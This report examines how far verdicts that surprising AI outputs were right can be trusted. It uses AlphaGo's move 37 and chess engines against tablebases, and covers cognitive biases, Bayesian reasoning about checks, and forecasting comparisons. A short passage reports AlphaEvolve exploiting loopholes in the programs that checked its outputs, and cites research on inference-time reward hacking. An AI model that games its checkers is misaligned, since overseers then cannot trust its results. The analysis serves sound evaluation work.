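# How reliable are verdicts that surprising AI outputs were correct?

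## What it means for a surprising output to be right

In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. On move 37 of the second game it put a stone where professionals did not expect one, and Michael Redmond, the professional commentating in English, thought it was a transmission error, according to the blog post *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016). AlphaGo won that game, and the move has been famous for its brilliance ever since. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, credits it with "incredible foresight".

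AI systems keep producing moves, proofs, diagnoses and hypotheses that specialists did not expect and that somebody later declares correct. In this report, an output is surprising if competent people gave it a low chance of being right before anyone checked it, and a verdict is an evaluator's judgment that it was right or wrong. How much trust such verdicts deserve depends on what led the evaluators to them, which is hard to determine for AlphaGo's move 37.

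Dean (2026) recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that Lee thought for more than twelve minutes before replying to AlphaGo's move. Lee later said the move had changed his mind about AlphaGo, which he had thought only calculated probabilities and now called creative. A champion's respect is some evidence that a move is good, though people also think for a long time about moves that are merely strange. DeepMind's engineers put the chance that a human would have played the move at 1 in 10,000, a figure that Google published after the match. That figure measures only how surprising the move was, since a hopeless blunder would score as low or lower.

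AlphaGo also kept a running estimate of who was winning. According to the American Go E-Journal's report of the game, *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016), Hassabis said afterwards that the program had been confident from the midway point, when the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. But this estimate is AlphaGo's assessment of its own play, so it isn't an independent check. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* raises this difficulty when it asks who, besides AlphaGo, could check the human commentators.

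The remaining evidence is the win, but the game lasted 211 moves, so it is hard to credit the result to one of them. Redmond told the American Go E-Journal the next day that Lee had had a pretty good chance until the middle game and then lost ground through "a few slack moves". *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* states that in analytical terms the move "did not win the game", and that its damage to Lee was psychological. Even a member of the AlphaGo team told the University of Toronto that it is hard in Go to decide which moves are decisive. Better evidence came only after people had changed their minds in 2016. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), the widely used Go program KataGo chose the same move after one preliminary exchange.

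### Four claims in one word

Some of the disagreement about move 37 is about Go, and some of it is about the word "right". Someone who says that an output was right may be claiming any of these:

1. The output was true, or it was the best of the available options.
2. It turned out well.
3. It was the best choice given what anyone could have known at the time.
4. It was right for the reasons given.

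An output can be right in one sense and wrong in another, as an invented case shows. An AI system advises surgery for a patient with a tumour. Hospital records show that surgery saves 60 in 100 patients like this one and that a drug saves 90. The system's stated reason is that the tumour has spread to the liver, where the drug does not work. The patient has the operation and recovers.

The advice to operate turned out well. It was still a poor choice on the day, because the drug offered much better odds and the scan in the patient's file showed a healthy liver. The scan also means that the system was not right for the reason it gave. The recovery doesn't show whether surgery was the better treatment, since the patient might have recovered on the drug too. But suppose that ten years later a newly invented test on a stored blood sample reveals a rare enzyme defect that would have made the drug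 fatal. Then surgery was the better treatment, though nobody could have known it at the time. In that case the advice led to a good outcome and recommended the better treatment, even though it was a poor choice on the available evidence and the system's reason for it was wrong.

If the system gives the same advice to 100 patients with the same odds, about 60 will recover. An evaluator who looks only at recoveries will therefore judge the bad advice right about 60 times. If the system had recommended the drug, the same evaluator would have judged that good advice wrong about ten times.

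Which claim matters depends on what the verdict is for. A mathematician mostly wants to know whether the theorem is true. The third claim matters to courts. Roese and Vohs point out in *Hindsight Bias* (2012) that in many countries the law allows defendants to be judged only by what they could reasonably have known when they acted. The fourth claim matters to anyone who plans to use the system again, because a program that reports liver tumours where there are none can be right about one patient by luck but will harm another.

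Go is simpler than medicine in one respect, because both players see the whole board and nothing hidden can turn up later as the enzyme defect did. The first and third claims therefore differ only in how much a player can calculate in the time available. Go is harder in another respect, because AlphaGo gave no reasons. Redmond's interview describes how the program arrived at the move. The part that recognises patterns had scored it very low, but the part that searches through possible continuations promoted it anyway. This isn't an argument that a Go player could judge sound or unsound, so the fourth claim can't apply until people supply reasons of their own.

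### How verdicts go wrong

A false acceptance is a verdict of "right" on a wrong output, as when a referee passes an AI-written proof whose central lemma is false. A false rejection is a verdict of "wrong" on a right output, as when a radiologist dismisses an AI system's warning about a shadow that is an early cancer. Whether a verdict is false depends on which of the four claims "right" stands for. Calling the surgery advice "right" is correct if the word means "best in fact", but a false acceptance if it means "best on the evidence".

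Counting either kind of error requires a reference standard, which is whatever evaluators treat as the true answer when they score an output. For the radiologist's shadow, it might be a biopsy. The standard can itself be wrong, which leads evaluators to misclassify outputs. If the standard is the majority view of three radiologists, evaluators will score an AI system as mistaken when it spots a cancer all three missed. This is a particular problem for surprising outputs, because an output only counts as surprising if competent people thought it was probably wrong, and a panel of those same people is a poor way to check it.

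Three well-known biases push verdicts off course even where the standard is sound.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable a result was once one knows it. A Go fan shows this bias if they thought move 37 was a mistake when it was played, but remember after the win having thought it looked promising. Roese and Vohs distinguish the bias from ordinary learning. A doctor who uses today's X-ray to plan today's treatment is learning, but one who uses it to claim that a colleague should have seen the tumour on last year's X-ray, which looked clean, is showing hindsight bias. New knowledge should inform decisions about what to do next, but it distorts judgments about what somebody should have known before.

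Outcome bias means rating a decision by how it turned out instead of by what anyone could have known when it was made. A hospital board shows this bias if it praises the surgery advice because the patient lived. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, found the effect in people who understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. So outcome bias can occur without a faulty memory or a wrong estimate of the odds. Someone can have "60 in 100" and "90 in 100" printed on the page and still rate the worse choice more highly because it turned out well. Bad outcomes can also lead to false rejections. The family of a patient who died on the better drug may never believe that the drug was good advice.

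Automation bias means following a machine's advice when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. For example, a pharmacist might fill a prescription at ten times the safe dose because the software proposed it, even though the patient's weight is in plain view on the same screen. Unlike the other two, automation bias occurs before anyone knows the outcome, and it leads to false acceptance.

### What a check compares the output with

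Evaluators have only a few ways to test an output, and each sets it against something different.

- An exact solution compares the output with the answer that a complete calculation yields, for instance every line of play from a position to the end of the game.
- A stronger judge compares it with the choice of a person or program with a better record at the task. In board games this is usually an engine, a program that plays the game and scores positions.
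- A formal proof, which is a proof written in code, lets a program such as Lean compare each step of an argument with the rules of logic.
- A repeated experiment compares what the output predicts with fresh observations.
- A later outcome compares it with what happened afterwards.
- Expert opinion compares it with what specialists already believe or can work out for themselves.

People confuse the first two too often. Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions by Hassabis's figure, and nobody has solved the full-sized game. Any verdict on move 37 that cites an engine therefore relies on a stronger judge, which can still be wrong. According to KataGo's notes on 7-by-7 boards, the engine misjudged positions around one of the important lines of play when analysing live. The slower procedure that builds its stored book of analysed positions caught this error and several others. If a top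 engine can misjudge positions on a board of 49 points, its opinion about a board of 361 is strong evidence but not proof.

Checking a formal proof tests the reasons given for a result, which few of these checks do. A theorem can be true even though the proof offered for it is wrong. In that case the first claim holds and the fourth fails, and a program that checks each step will find the error. Repeated experiments test the reasons only partly. If ten experiments match a hypothesis's prediction, the prediction is reliable, but some other mechanism may be producing the same results.

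Later outcomes are usually the easiest evidence to get. They test the second claim directly and the other three poorly, as the surgery case showed. How well they test the first depends on how tightly the output controls the result. Standing for fifty years under heavy traffic is a severe test of a bridge design that a program proposed, while winning a long game of Go is only a mild test of any single move.

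Expert opinion varies most in quality, because it depends heavily on what the experts knew when they gave it. After the second game, for example, Lee said at the press conference that he had never felt he was leading. Redmond, who had followed every move, thought Lee had been in the game until the middle. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* cites an expert commentary that put Lee ahead for several stretches after move 37. All were able judges of Go, and at least Lee and Redmond spoke after they knew who had won.

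### Telling a reason from a rationalization

Explanations of move 37 appeared soon after the result. On the day of the game, Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, went through AlphaGo's odd choices one by one. AlphaGo had built a position at the top of the board when professionals would first have extended along the bottom, and it had played a probing move much earlier than usual. Kierulf wrote that with move 37 AlphaGo "makes the whole thing work". That may well be so, but the same list of broken conventions would have explained a defeat just as well.

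A rationalization is a justification that someone fits to an output they already believe is right, and would have found just as easily if the output had been wrong. For example, a student who copies the answer from the back of the book and then builds a derivation to reach it is rationalizing, because they would have "derived" a misprint just as easily. If the same evaluator would have found an equally good justification for a different or wrong output, the justification is no evidence that the output was right.

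Satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a surprising output is right. Roese and Vohs report that surprising outcomes can increase hindsight bias, but only if people find a coherent explanation that resolves the surprise, and that better explanations produce more bias. An evaluator who has just made sense of a baffling output is therefore poorly placed to judge how baffling it was.

Hassabis's remark that about a hundred moves after move 37 the stone stood in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win does little, on its own, to show that the move was better than the ordinary one. If AlphaGo had instead played at P7, the point that Redmond thought more normal, and had won, a commentator who knew the result could probably have said the same about that stone. By the end of a long game the fighting has spread over most of the board, so a stone near the centre will usually be close to something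 that matters.

*Stonefight at the Goke Corral* is more useful, partly because it records a change of mind. It reports that the stone first looked like a beginner's move, one that let Lee wall off the whole right side of the board by playing at Q10. The later explanation is that the stone also had influence towards the centre and the north. Readers can check this explanation against the rest of the game. If it is correct, Lee should have had trouble taking the wall, and he did not play Q10. He felt he had to defend the north instead, and by the closing phase AlphaGo had forced him back two rows from where the wall would have stood. The game could have contradicted this explanation, which would have been even more convincing if someone had written it down at move 37, before Lee replied.

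Evaluators can build the test into their procedure by recording what an explanation predicts before they learn the result. Or a colleague can give them the system's output and a plausible wrong one, unlabelled, and ask them to make the best case for each. If the two cases are equally strong, neither should count. Explanations of why an output must be wrong can be tested the same way. Experts produce these just as easily, as when move 37 was explained as "a beginner's move".

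An explanation that fails the test may still be true, and the output may still be right, just as the student's derivation is sometimes valid. But the evaluator has to find that out with another check, and give the explanation no weight until then.

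## How much a check should raise belief in a surprising output

How much a passed check should raise belief in an output depends on how often the check passes correct outputs and how often it passes wrong ones. The final level of belief also depends on the initial level, which is usually low for a surprising output.

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 surprising outputs, of which 50, or 5%, are right. A check that passes 90% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones would accept 45 right outputs and 95 wrong ones. Since 45 of the 140 accepted outputs are right, passing the check raises the probability that an output is right from 5% to 32%.

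The same count gives the general rule. Let R be the number of right outputs and W the number of wrong ones. Let t be the check's true acceptance rate, the share of right outputs that it passes, and f its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that it passes. The check accepts t × R right outputs and f × W wrong ones, so the odds that an accepted output is right are:

odds after a passed check = (R ÷ W) × (t ÷ f)

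R ÷ W is the odds before the check, called the prior odds. The strength of the check is t ÷ f, here 90 ÷ 10, or 9. Multiplying prior odds of 1 to 19 by 9 gives odds of 9 to 19, which is a probability of 9 ÷ (9 + 19), the same 32%. Statisticians call this the odds form of Bayes' theorem.

The 10% is the share of wrong outputs that pass, not the share of passing outputs that are wrong, which is 68%. If half of all the system's outputs had been right, 90% of those that passed the same check would have been right. So an evaluator who learned to trust a check on ordinary outputs will trust it too much on surprising ones. Improving the check helps mainly if it lets fewer wrong outputs through. Raising t from 90% to 100% increases the share of passing outputs that are right from 32% to only 34%, while cutting f from 10% to 1% increases it to 83%.

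A failed check multiplies the odds that an output is correct by (1 − t) ÷ (1 − f), which is one ninth here. Of the 860 outputs the evaluator rejects, five are correct. These are a tenth of the system's correct outputs, but finding them would require reviewing an average of 172 rejected outputs for each one.

### Second opinions

A second check multiplies the odds again, by the ratio of its pass rate for right outputs to its pass rate for wrong ones, counting only outputs that passed the first check. If its errors are independent of the first check's, it still passes 90% of the right outputs and 10% of the wrong ones. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, it passes everything the first check passed and leaves the odds unchanged.

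| Checks passed | Right outputs left | Wrong outputs left | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| One | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Two, with independent errors | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| Two, where the second passes half of the first one's false acceptances | 40.5 | 47.5 | 46% |
| Two, with identical errors | 45 | 95 | 32% |

In practice, different checks often make the same errors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were each accepted as correct by at least six of eight AI judges.

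Taking a majority vote of such judges can even make matters worse. Iyengar proves that this happens, given enough candidate answers to choose from, whenever voting increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Suppose that each judge has a 90% chance of passing any right output. One wrong output in eight is plausible enough to have an 80% chance of passing each judge, and judges never pass the other wrong ones. Each judge's false acceptance rate is still 10%. But on a large panel, each plausible wrong output will get a majority, so the panel's rate is 12.5%. The panel will pass all 50 right outputs and about 119 wrong ones, so 30% of what it accepts is right, compared with 32% for a single judge.

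### Whether surprise is evidence of error

The same rule can treat an expert's surprise as a failed check. Suppose a system is right nine times in ten, and experts are surprised by 10% of its right outputs and 60% of its wrong ones. Their surprise divides the odds that an output is right by six, from 9 to 1 down to 9 to 6, so a surprising output has a 60% chance of being right.

Now suppose the system knows a great deal that the experts don't, and 50% of its right outputs surprise them. The odds fall only to 7.5 to 1, a probability of 88%, because surprise mostly reflects the experts' ignorance. The size of the drop depends on how much more often wrong outputs surprise the experts than right ones do. An evaluator can measure that by settling a batch of old disagreements with a check that doesn't depend on the experts' opinion.

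An evaluator should also count surprise only once. The 5% base rate in the first example already applied to surprising outputs, so an evaluator who started from it and then lowered their estimate because the output was surprising would be too sceptical.

### Famous successes and long searches

People often estimate a base rate from the cases they have heard of. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), which tests AI systems on 68 unsolved problems, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". It calls announced solutions a numerator without a denominator. The denominator, the number of problems attempted, can be large. In one screening of 700 conjectures, described in *From Solvers to Research* (2026), AI produced five seemingly new solutions and found existing solutions to eight other problems.

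Unreported failures mislead people about how likely the next output is to be right and make weak checks look more reliable than they are, though they don't make a valid proof invalid. Of the 140 outputs that passed the single check, 95 were wrong. If 60 of those go unreported, the public record will show 45 right outputs and 35 wrong ones, and the check will seem to be right 56% of the time. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by reporting on all 67 problems given to AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for mathematical constructions, including those where it did not match known results.

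Selection can also happen before anyone sees an output, because many systems generate a large number of candidates and submit one that passes a check. Suppose a system faces 1,000 problems and can solve 50 of them. With one attempt at each, the check from the first example accepts 45 right answers and 95 wrong ones. If the system instead makes up to 20 attempts at each problem and submits the first that passes, it will submit a right answer on practically all of the 50. On each of the other 950, the chance that the check rejects 20 different wrong answers in a row is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 12%, so the system will submit a wrong answer on about 835 of them. Only 6% of the accepted answers are now right, barely more than the 5% base rate.

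The check is as good as before, but an evaluator who doesn't know about the other attempts will still think an accepted answer has a 32% chance of being right. This error would be smaller if the system's wrong answers to a problem were so alike that they passed or failed the check together.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a similar effect in code. They had language models write short programs until one passed a limited set of tests, then ran a much larger set to check whether that program worked. Weaker models got more faulty programs past the limited tests. When the researchers gave a point for a working program and subtracted points for a faulty one, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for extra attempts. When the penalty for a faulty program was high, the best number for a weak model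 could be zero.

Choosing the highest-scoring candidate creates a related problem called the winner's curse, because the winner is likely to be one that the scorer overrated. If 1,000 candidates are equally good and the scorer's random errors have a standard deviation of one point, the top score will be about 3.2 points too high on average, compared with 1.5 points for the best of ten. For K candidates, this overestimate grows roughly as √(2 ln K), a standard result that *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) applies to AI evaluators. Averaging ten scorers with independent errors would reduce the overestimate from 3.2 points to 1.0, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it only falls to 2.4. AlphaGo chose move 37 by search, so the winner's curse is another reason to discount its own confidence in the move.

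A flaw in the scorer can be so rare that ordinary testing misses it. If one candidate in 1,000 exploits a loophole and earns a perfect score, a search through ten candidates has a 1% chance of including one, while a search through 5,000 has a 99% chance. More searching can therefore make the chosen output worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes several patterns that can occur, including this one, in which true quality improves with more selection up to a point and then declines.

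Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes in the programs that checked its outputs. Some problems required a condition to hold everywhere, such as a function being positive, but the checking program tested only an approximation. For instance, a program that tests a function at a thousand points will accept one that is negative only between those points.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

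People can sometimes safely judge work they could never have done themselves, because checking an answer can be easier than producing it. For example, finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the extreme case of two 1,000-digit primes multiplied together, where recovering the primes is practically impossible but checking them takes a split second. Wrong factors never multiply to the right number, so the false acceptance rate is zero, and it doesn't matter how surprising the answer was or how many others the system tried first.

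Formal proofs come close to this. If a proof checker passed one wrong proof in a million, the odds of 1 to 19 would become about 47,000 to 1. Adamczewski and Bloom list what their procedure still relies on: the core of Lean that checks the steps, the program that confirms the submission proves the required statement, and the protected environment in which that program runs. People must also check that the statement in code means what the mathematicians meant. In part of one problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, "density" could be interpreted in more than one way. An AI agent disproved the conjecture on one reading and proved it on another, and a third reading remains open. The claim that the AI proved the conjecture may therefore be right or wrong, depending on the reading, even though both proofs are valid.

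Formal checking can also lead to false rejections. A system may have a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, perhaps because the argument relies on standard results that Lean's library lacks.

Some test designers look for open problems whose answers are objects that a program can check, such as a graph or a formula. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) presents 113 problems chosen because candidate solutions are hard to produce but efficient to check. Adamczewski and Bloom object that most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, which a graph or formula cannot supply. A formula that matches a known value to many decimal places may also still be wrong. Checking programs can miss right answers as well. In July 2026, two problems were removed from another set of open problems because their checkers could not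 detect correct solutions reliably enough.

Computer science offers some support for the general claim that checking an answer is easier than finding one, but less than people often suppose. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to a Sudoku or many other kinds of puzzle, and most researchers believe that for some of these puzzles no program can always find an answer quickly. But that belief concerns only problems whose answers are quick to check, and it doesn't show that a Go move or an economic plan can be checked quickly.

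To prove that a Go move wins, a checker needs an answer to every possible reply, then to every reply to that answer, and so on. With about 200 legal replies each time, covering only the opponent's next four moves means following 1.6 billion lines of play. Lee Sedol made 87 more moves after AlphaGo's move 37. Checking a judgment about a mid-game position therefore can't be much easier than making it, unless the checker is a stronger player.

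Long-term plans are even harder to check. If an AI system proposes flood defences meant to protect a city for fifty years, engineers can check the plan's arithmetic now, but they can't yet observe the storms the defences will face. They have to rely on a forecast, which may make the same assumptions about the climate as the plan does.

Software falls in between. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to write, though people can quickly check that it works. *The Verification Horizon* argues that for AI coding agents, checking code has become harder than writing it, because any check is only a proxy for what people want, which they never fully specify. Both have a point, since a user can see within a minute that photos load, but showing that no stranger can steal them means ruling out every possible attack. An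 insecure site loads photos just as well as a secure one, so t ÷ f for that quick look is about 1, and seeing the photos load should not change anyone's belief that the site is secure.

### Judging outputs that are probabilities

A forecast of an 80% chance of rain may have been good even if the day stays dry, because a fifth of such days should be dry. Under the odds rule, a single outcome is weak evidence. Suppose a bot estimates that events of a certain kind happen 80% of the time, an expert estimates 60%, and an evaluator thinks each equally likely to be correct. If one such event happens, the odds in the bot's favour move from even to 80 to 60, which raises the evaluator's belief in the bot's estimate from 50% to 57%. If 80 out of 100 such events happen, the odds reach about 9,400 to 1.

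A scoring rule extends this comparison to questions with different probabilities. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. One proper rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has probability q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can change only (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q.

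Squaring the difference matters because, under a rule that used the plain difference, a forecaster who believed there was an 80% chance of rain could expect a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 80% but only 0.20 for reporting 100%.

Forecasters also need to answer the same questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

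Metaculus, a forecasting website, ran such a comparison in early 2026. It combined the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another, then scored both on 99 questions. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. The bot team finished 1.25 points per question behind, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 points ahead. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, which brought the average scores close together. Counting only wins would have made the professionals look clearly superior.

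Metaculus warns against calling this a tie. The data are consistent with a small lead for either side, and because the interval narrows only with the square root of the number of questions, it would take roughly 800 questions to distinguish a true gap of 1.25 points from zero. The next season was also inconclusive. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). If the teams were truly equal, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The same caution applies to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) explains that parity here means the two groups are statistically indistinguishable.

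The evidence that bots have improved is much stronger. In the second quarter of 2025, the Metaculus bot team was 20.03 points behind, with an interval of 11.41 to 28.63 points, which doesn't overlap the interval for spring 2026.

The winner's curse also affects rankings of individual forecasters, because the leader among many entrants has probably been lucky as well as good. In spring 2026, one bot answered only 51 of 297 questions, but its average score would have put it in the top five. Metaculus ranks entrants by total score partly so that a short run of luck doesn't decide the order.

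An evaluator judging a bot's surprising forecasts should choose the questions before the results are known. For instance, the evaluator could include every question on which the bot gives an event at least a 40% chance and professionals give it 5%. If the professionals are right, about five in every hundred of those events will still happen. A company that publicised only those five could make a useless bot look accurate.

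## Surprising Go and chess moves re-examined

Board games give good evidence about surprising outputs because anyone can set up the position again and have a stronger player analyze it. For Go, that player is usually KataGo, a free program far stronger than the 2016 version of AlphaGo.

### AlphaGo's move 37

AlphaGo played move 37 early in the game. Lee had a stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge, and AlphaGo, playing Black, put its own stone diagonally beside it on the fifth line. Go players call this a shoulder hit. It presses the opponent's stone towards the edge, giving up territory there in exchange for influence over the middle of the board. Professionals were used to shoulder hits one line nearer the edge. A shoulder hit on the fifth line offers the opponent a wider strip of territory, which most professionals had learned to consider too much to give up.

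Redmond, who suspected a transmission error, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it to another point. The commentators said they did not understand the move, then said such moves were supposed to be bad, and then began to wonder. Bailey (2017) recalls in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that once they got over the shock, they used words like "beautiful" and "creative". Nobody in the room played better than AlphaGo, so the commentators had little new evidence except how the game was turning out, and their later praise may reflect outcome bias.

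Stronger programs have since provided better evidence. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, reports that a recent version of its neural network puts about 25% of its initial weight on move 37. The network assigns this weight before any search, as a first estimate of which moves are worth examining. Wu also reports that KataGo's evaluation of the position barely changes over move 37 and the next two or three moves, that Lee's reply was fine, and that both players had other options about equally good.

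KataGo's 25% is compatible with DeepMind's figure of 1 in 10,000 because the two measure different things. DeepMind's figure came from an AlphaGo network trained to predict human moves. KataGo's network learned from games the program played against itself, so its figure reflects what strong programs play. The gap mostly shows how far professional habits in 2016 were from strong play in this kind of position.

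Wu's report supports the claims that move 37 was sound, that professionals did not expect it, and that AlphaGo judged the position better than they did. It does not support the claim that the move won the game, or that it was the only good one. The move also does not seem to need deep calculation, since a modern network ranks it highly without search, although AlphaGo itself needed a search to find it. The commentators who took it for a mistake made a false rejection. Calling it the winning move is a false acceptance, because the analysis supports only a much weaker claim.

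Bailey argues that AlphaGo might easily have played a different move. Its training and search both relied on random sampling, so a second copy of the program, or the same copy on another day, could have chosen differently. One would expect this if several moves were about equally good.

KataGo's design descends from AlphaGo's, so the two programs may share some errors. But Wu says that programs of this kind are strongest in quiet positions with many reasonable moves, where the player has to weigh small long-term advantages, and weakest where the result depends on one long, exact calculation. Move 37 was played in a quiet position, so KataGo is about as good a tool for evaluating it as anyone could ask for.

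KataGo cannot show why AlphaGo played move 37, though. Grandmasters have learned some new chess ideas from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, but Wu doubts that anyone can usefully explain move 37 in words. The move depends on a feel for which positions will turn out well over the next 50 to 100 moves. If Wu is right, the confident explanations in Go commentaries are mostly rationalizations of a move that happens to be good.

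### Lee Sedol's move 78

In the fourth game, Lee was playing White and was behind when he wedged a stone between black stones in the centre at move 78. The Chinese professional Gu Li called the move "the hand of God". According to DeepMind, AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing there at about 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37. Hassabis wrote on the day that AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was a mistake, but that the program still estimated its chance of winning at about 70% then, and that the estimate collapsed only around move 87. Lee won the game.

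The move does not work against best play. Professionals and engines later found replies that leave Black ahead. In a 2019 interview with the news agency Yonhap, Lee played down the move and attributed AlphaGo's collapse to a bug.

Lee may still have chosen well. In a lost position, every move loses against a perfect opponent, so a perfect judge who looks only at the final result will rate them all the same. The sensible choice is the move that the actual opponent is most likely to answer wrongly. Lee could not have known that AlphaGo would go wrong here, but he needed complications, and move 78 created them. It is accurate to call the move a brilliant practical try, but it did not force a win, because Lee's lost position became a won one only when AlphaGo replied wrongly.

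Move 78 is in one way easier to check than move 37. A claimed refutation of move 78 is a definite sequence of moves in one part of the board, and any strong player can look for a flaw in it. Nobody can refute or prove move 37 that way, because its value is spread over the rest of the game. An evaluator who trusts neither KataGo nor the professionals can still make some progress in checking move 78.

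### Deep Blue's random move

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who won the first game. On move 44 of that game, Deep Blue moved a rook to a square where it seemed to do nothing, and its operators resigned a move later.

Nate Silver made this move famous in his book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, told Silver that a bug caused it. The program had failed to choose a move and played one at random. Kasparov and his team, unaware of this, worked out that the more natural rook move would also have lost, after a long sequence, and reportedly concluded that Deep Blue had seen checkmate twenty or more moves ahead. In the popular version of the story, this supposed foresight unnerved Kasparov so badly that he lost the match.

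The evidence is strongest for the bug itself. Campbell had first-hand knowledge and was admitting a flaw in the machine, though his admission reached a wide audience only fifteen years later. The evidence for how Kasparov interpreted the move comes mainly from Frederic Friedel, a friend and adviser who was with him at the match and wrote about their conversation. Friedel's account is good evidence of what Kasparov said that evening, but weaker evidence of what he believed for the rest of the week. The claim that the bug cost Kasparov the match is speculation. He has denied it, and he had other reasons to be unsettled, because Deep Blue played patient, strategic moves in the second game that he did not expect from a computer.

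The explanation that Kasparov's team found is still a good example of a rationalization. Every move loses in a lost position, so a determined analyst can nearly always find some other defeat that a strange move avoided. The team's analysis of the natural move may have been correct, but it could not show that Deep Blue had done the same analysis, because it would have looked equally convincing for almost any move the random fallback might have produced.

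The end of the second game is a clearer case of too much trust in the machine. Kasparov resigned in a position that analysts soon showed he could have drawn. By most accounts, he assumed Deep Blue would not have allowed a draw, so he did not search hard enough for one.

### Engines against exact answers

Modern engines evaluate moves much better than the commentators of 1997 or 2016 did. They beat every human in even games, and anyone can rerun their analysis. But a winning record shows only that an engine makes fewer or smaller mistakes than its opponents, not how many it still makes.

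From the starting position of Go or chess, perfect play by both sides always leads to the same result. But Haque, Husna and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that when strong engines play themselves, each colour wins some of the games. In at least some of those games, therefore, one side must have thrown away a better result.

To count the mistakes, researchers need positions where the result under perfect play is known. Chess tablebases give that result for every position with up to seven pieces. Haque and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a free engine built on AlphaZero's methods, against the tablebases for three and four pieces and a random 1% sample of one difficult five-piece ending. They counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result, such as by turning a win into a draw. The strongest network they used dated from May 2021.

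With three pieces, the engine made almost no mistakes. With four, the strong network made 20 to 80 times fewer mistakes than an earlier version with less training, and searching ahead removed most, but not all, of the rest. In the five-piece ending, with about 683,000 winning positions and 148,000 drawn ones, the engine was much worse at holding draws than wins. Even a small search removed every mistake in positions where the decisive difference appeared soon enough, and the remaining mistakes were in positions where it appeared many moves later.

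In one position, two king moves won and a third only drew. The engine preferred the drawing move, and its analysis showed no sign of the error after 6,000 simulated continuations. It changed its choice only after 12,000. A reviewer who stopped the analysis early would have marked both winning moves as inferior.

Go has no tablebases, because the board fills up during the game instead of emptying. *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) instead used endgames in which settled stones divide the board into regions that do not affect one another. A solver can work out the exact value of each region and the best order in which to play them. Husna and Müller started with 22 problems from a mathematical book on Go, each of which White can win by half a point. They added positions created by letting the solver play some of these games to the end, along with a set of simplified endgames. KataGo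 had to choose a move that kept the best possible result.

| Positions | Number | Correct without search | Correct with a small search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Same problems, with the regions clearly separated | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Later stages of solved games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified endgames | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The figures are for KataGo's stronger network. A small search means 100 visits, where a visit is one step of the search. The later positions were easier partly because many had four to ten correct moves, while the original problems had one or two.

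Husna and Müller also had KataGo play positions out against the solver. Starting from positions that it should have won, KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of games, which corresponds to the 109 wins out of 120 that Haque and colleagues list. The solver won all 120 from the same side. (The paper gives KataGo 500 visits a move and the talk gives it 100.)

The 90.8% accuracy figure for KataGo applies only to these endgames, where losing a single point is enough to lose the game. In an ordinary game, the leader can often lose several points and still win. Both engines have also improved since the researchers tested them. Still, the result shows that an engine far stronger than any human can fail at problems that have a complete mathematical solution.

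The types of error matter more to an evaluator than the overall rate. KataGo often chose to capture stones when a quieter move was worth slightly more. In one problem, its network initially gave White's only winning move 10% of the weight and three losing moves 35%, 17% and 11%. Over more than 200,000 visits, the search switched between the losing moves and never settled on the winning one. KataGo put White's chances at about a third, although White had a certain win. An evaluator who relied on KataGo would have rejected the winning move.

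More search can even make the verdict worse. In another position, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 visits, then switched to a losing one as the search continued. The strong network's overall accuracy rose at first with more search, then began to fall. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an engine's final choice is better than an earlier one, especially if the choice keeps changing.

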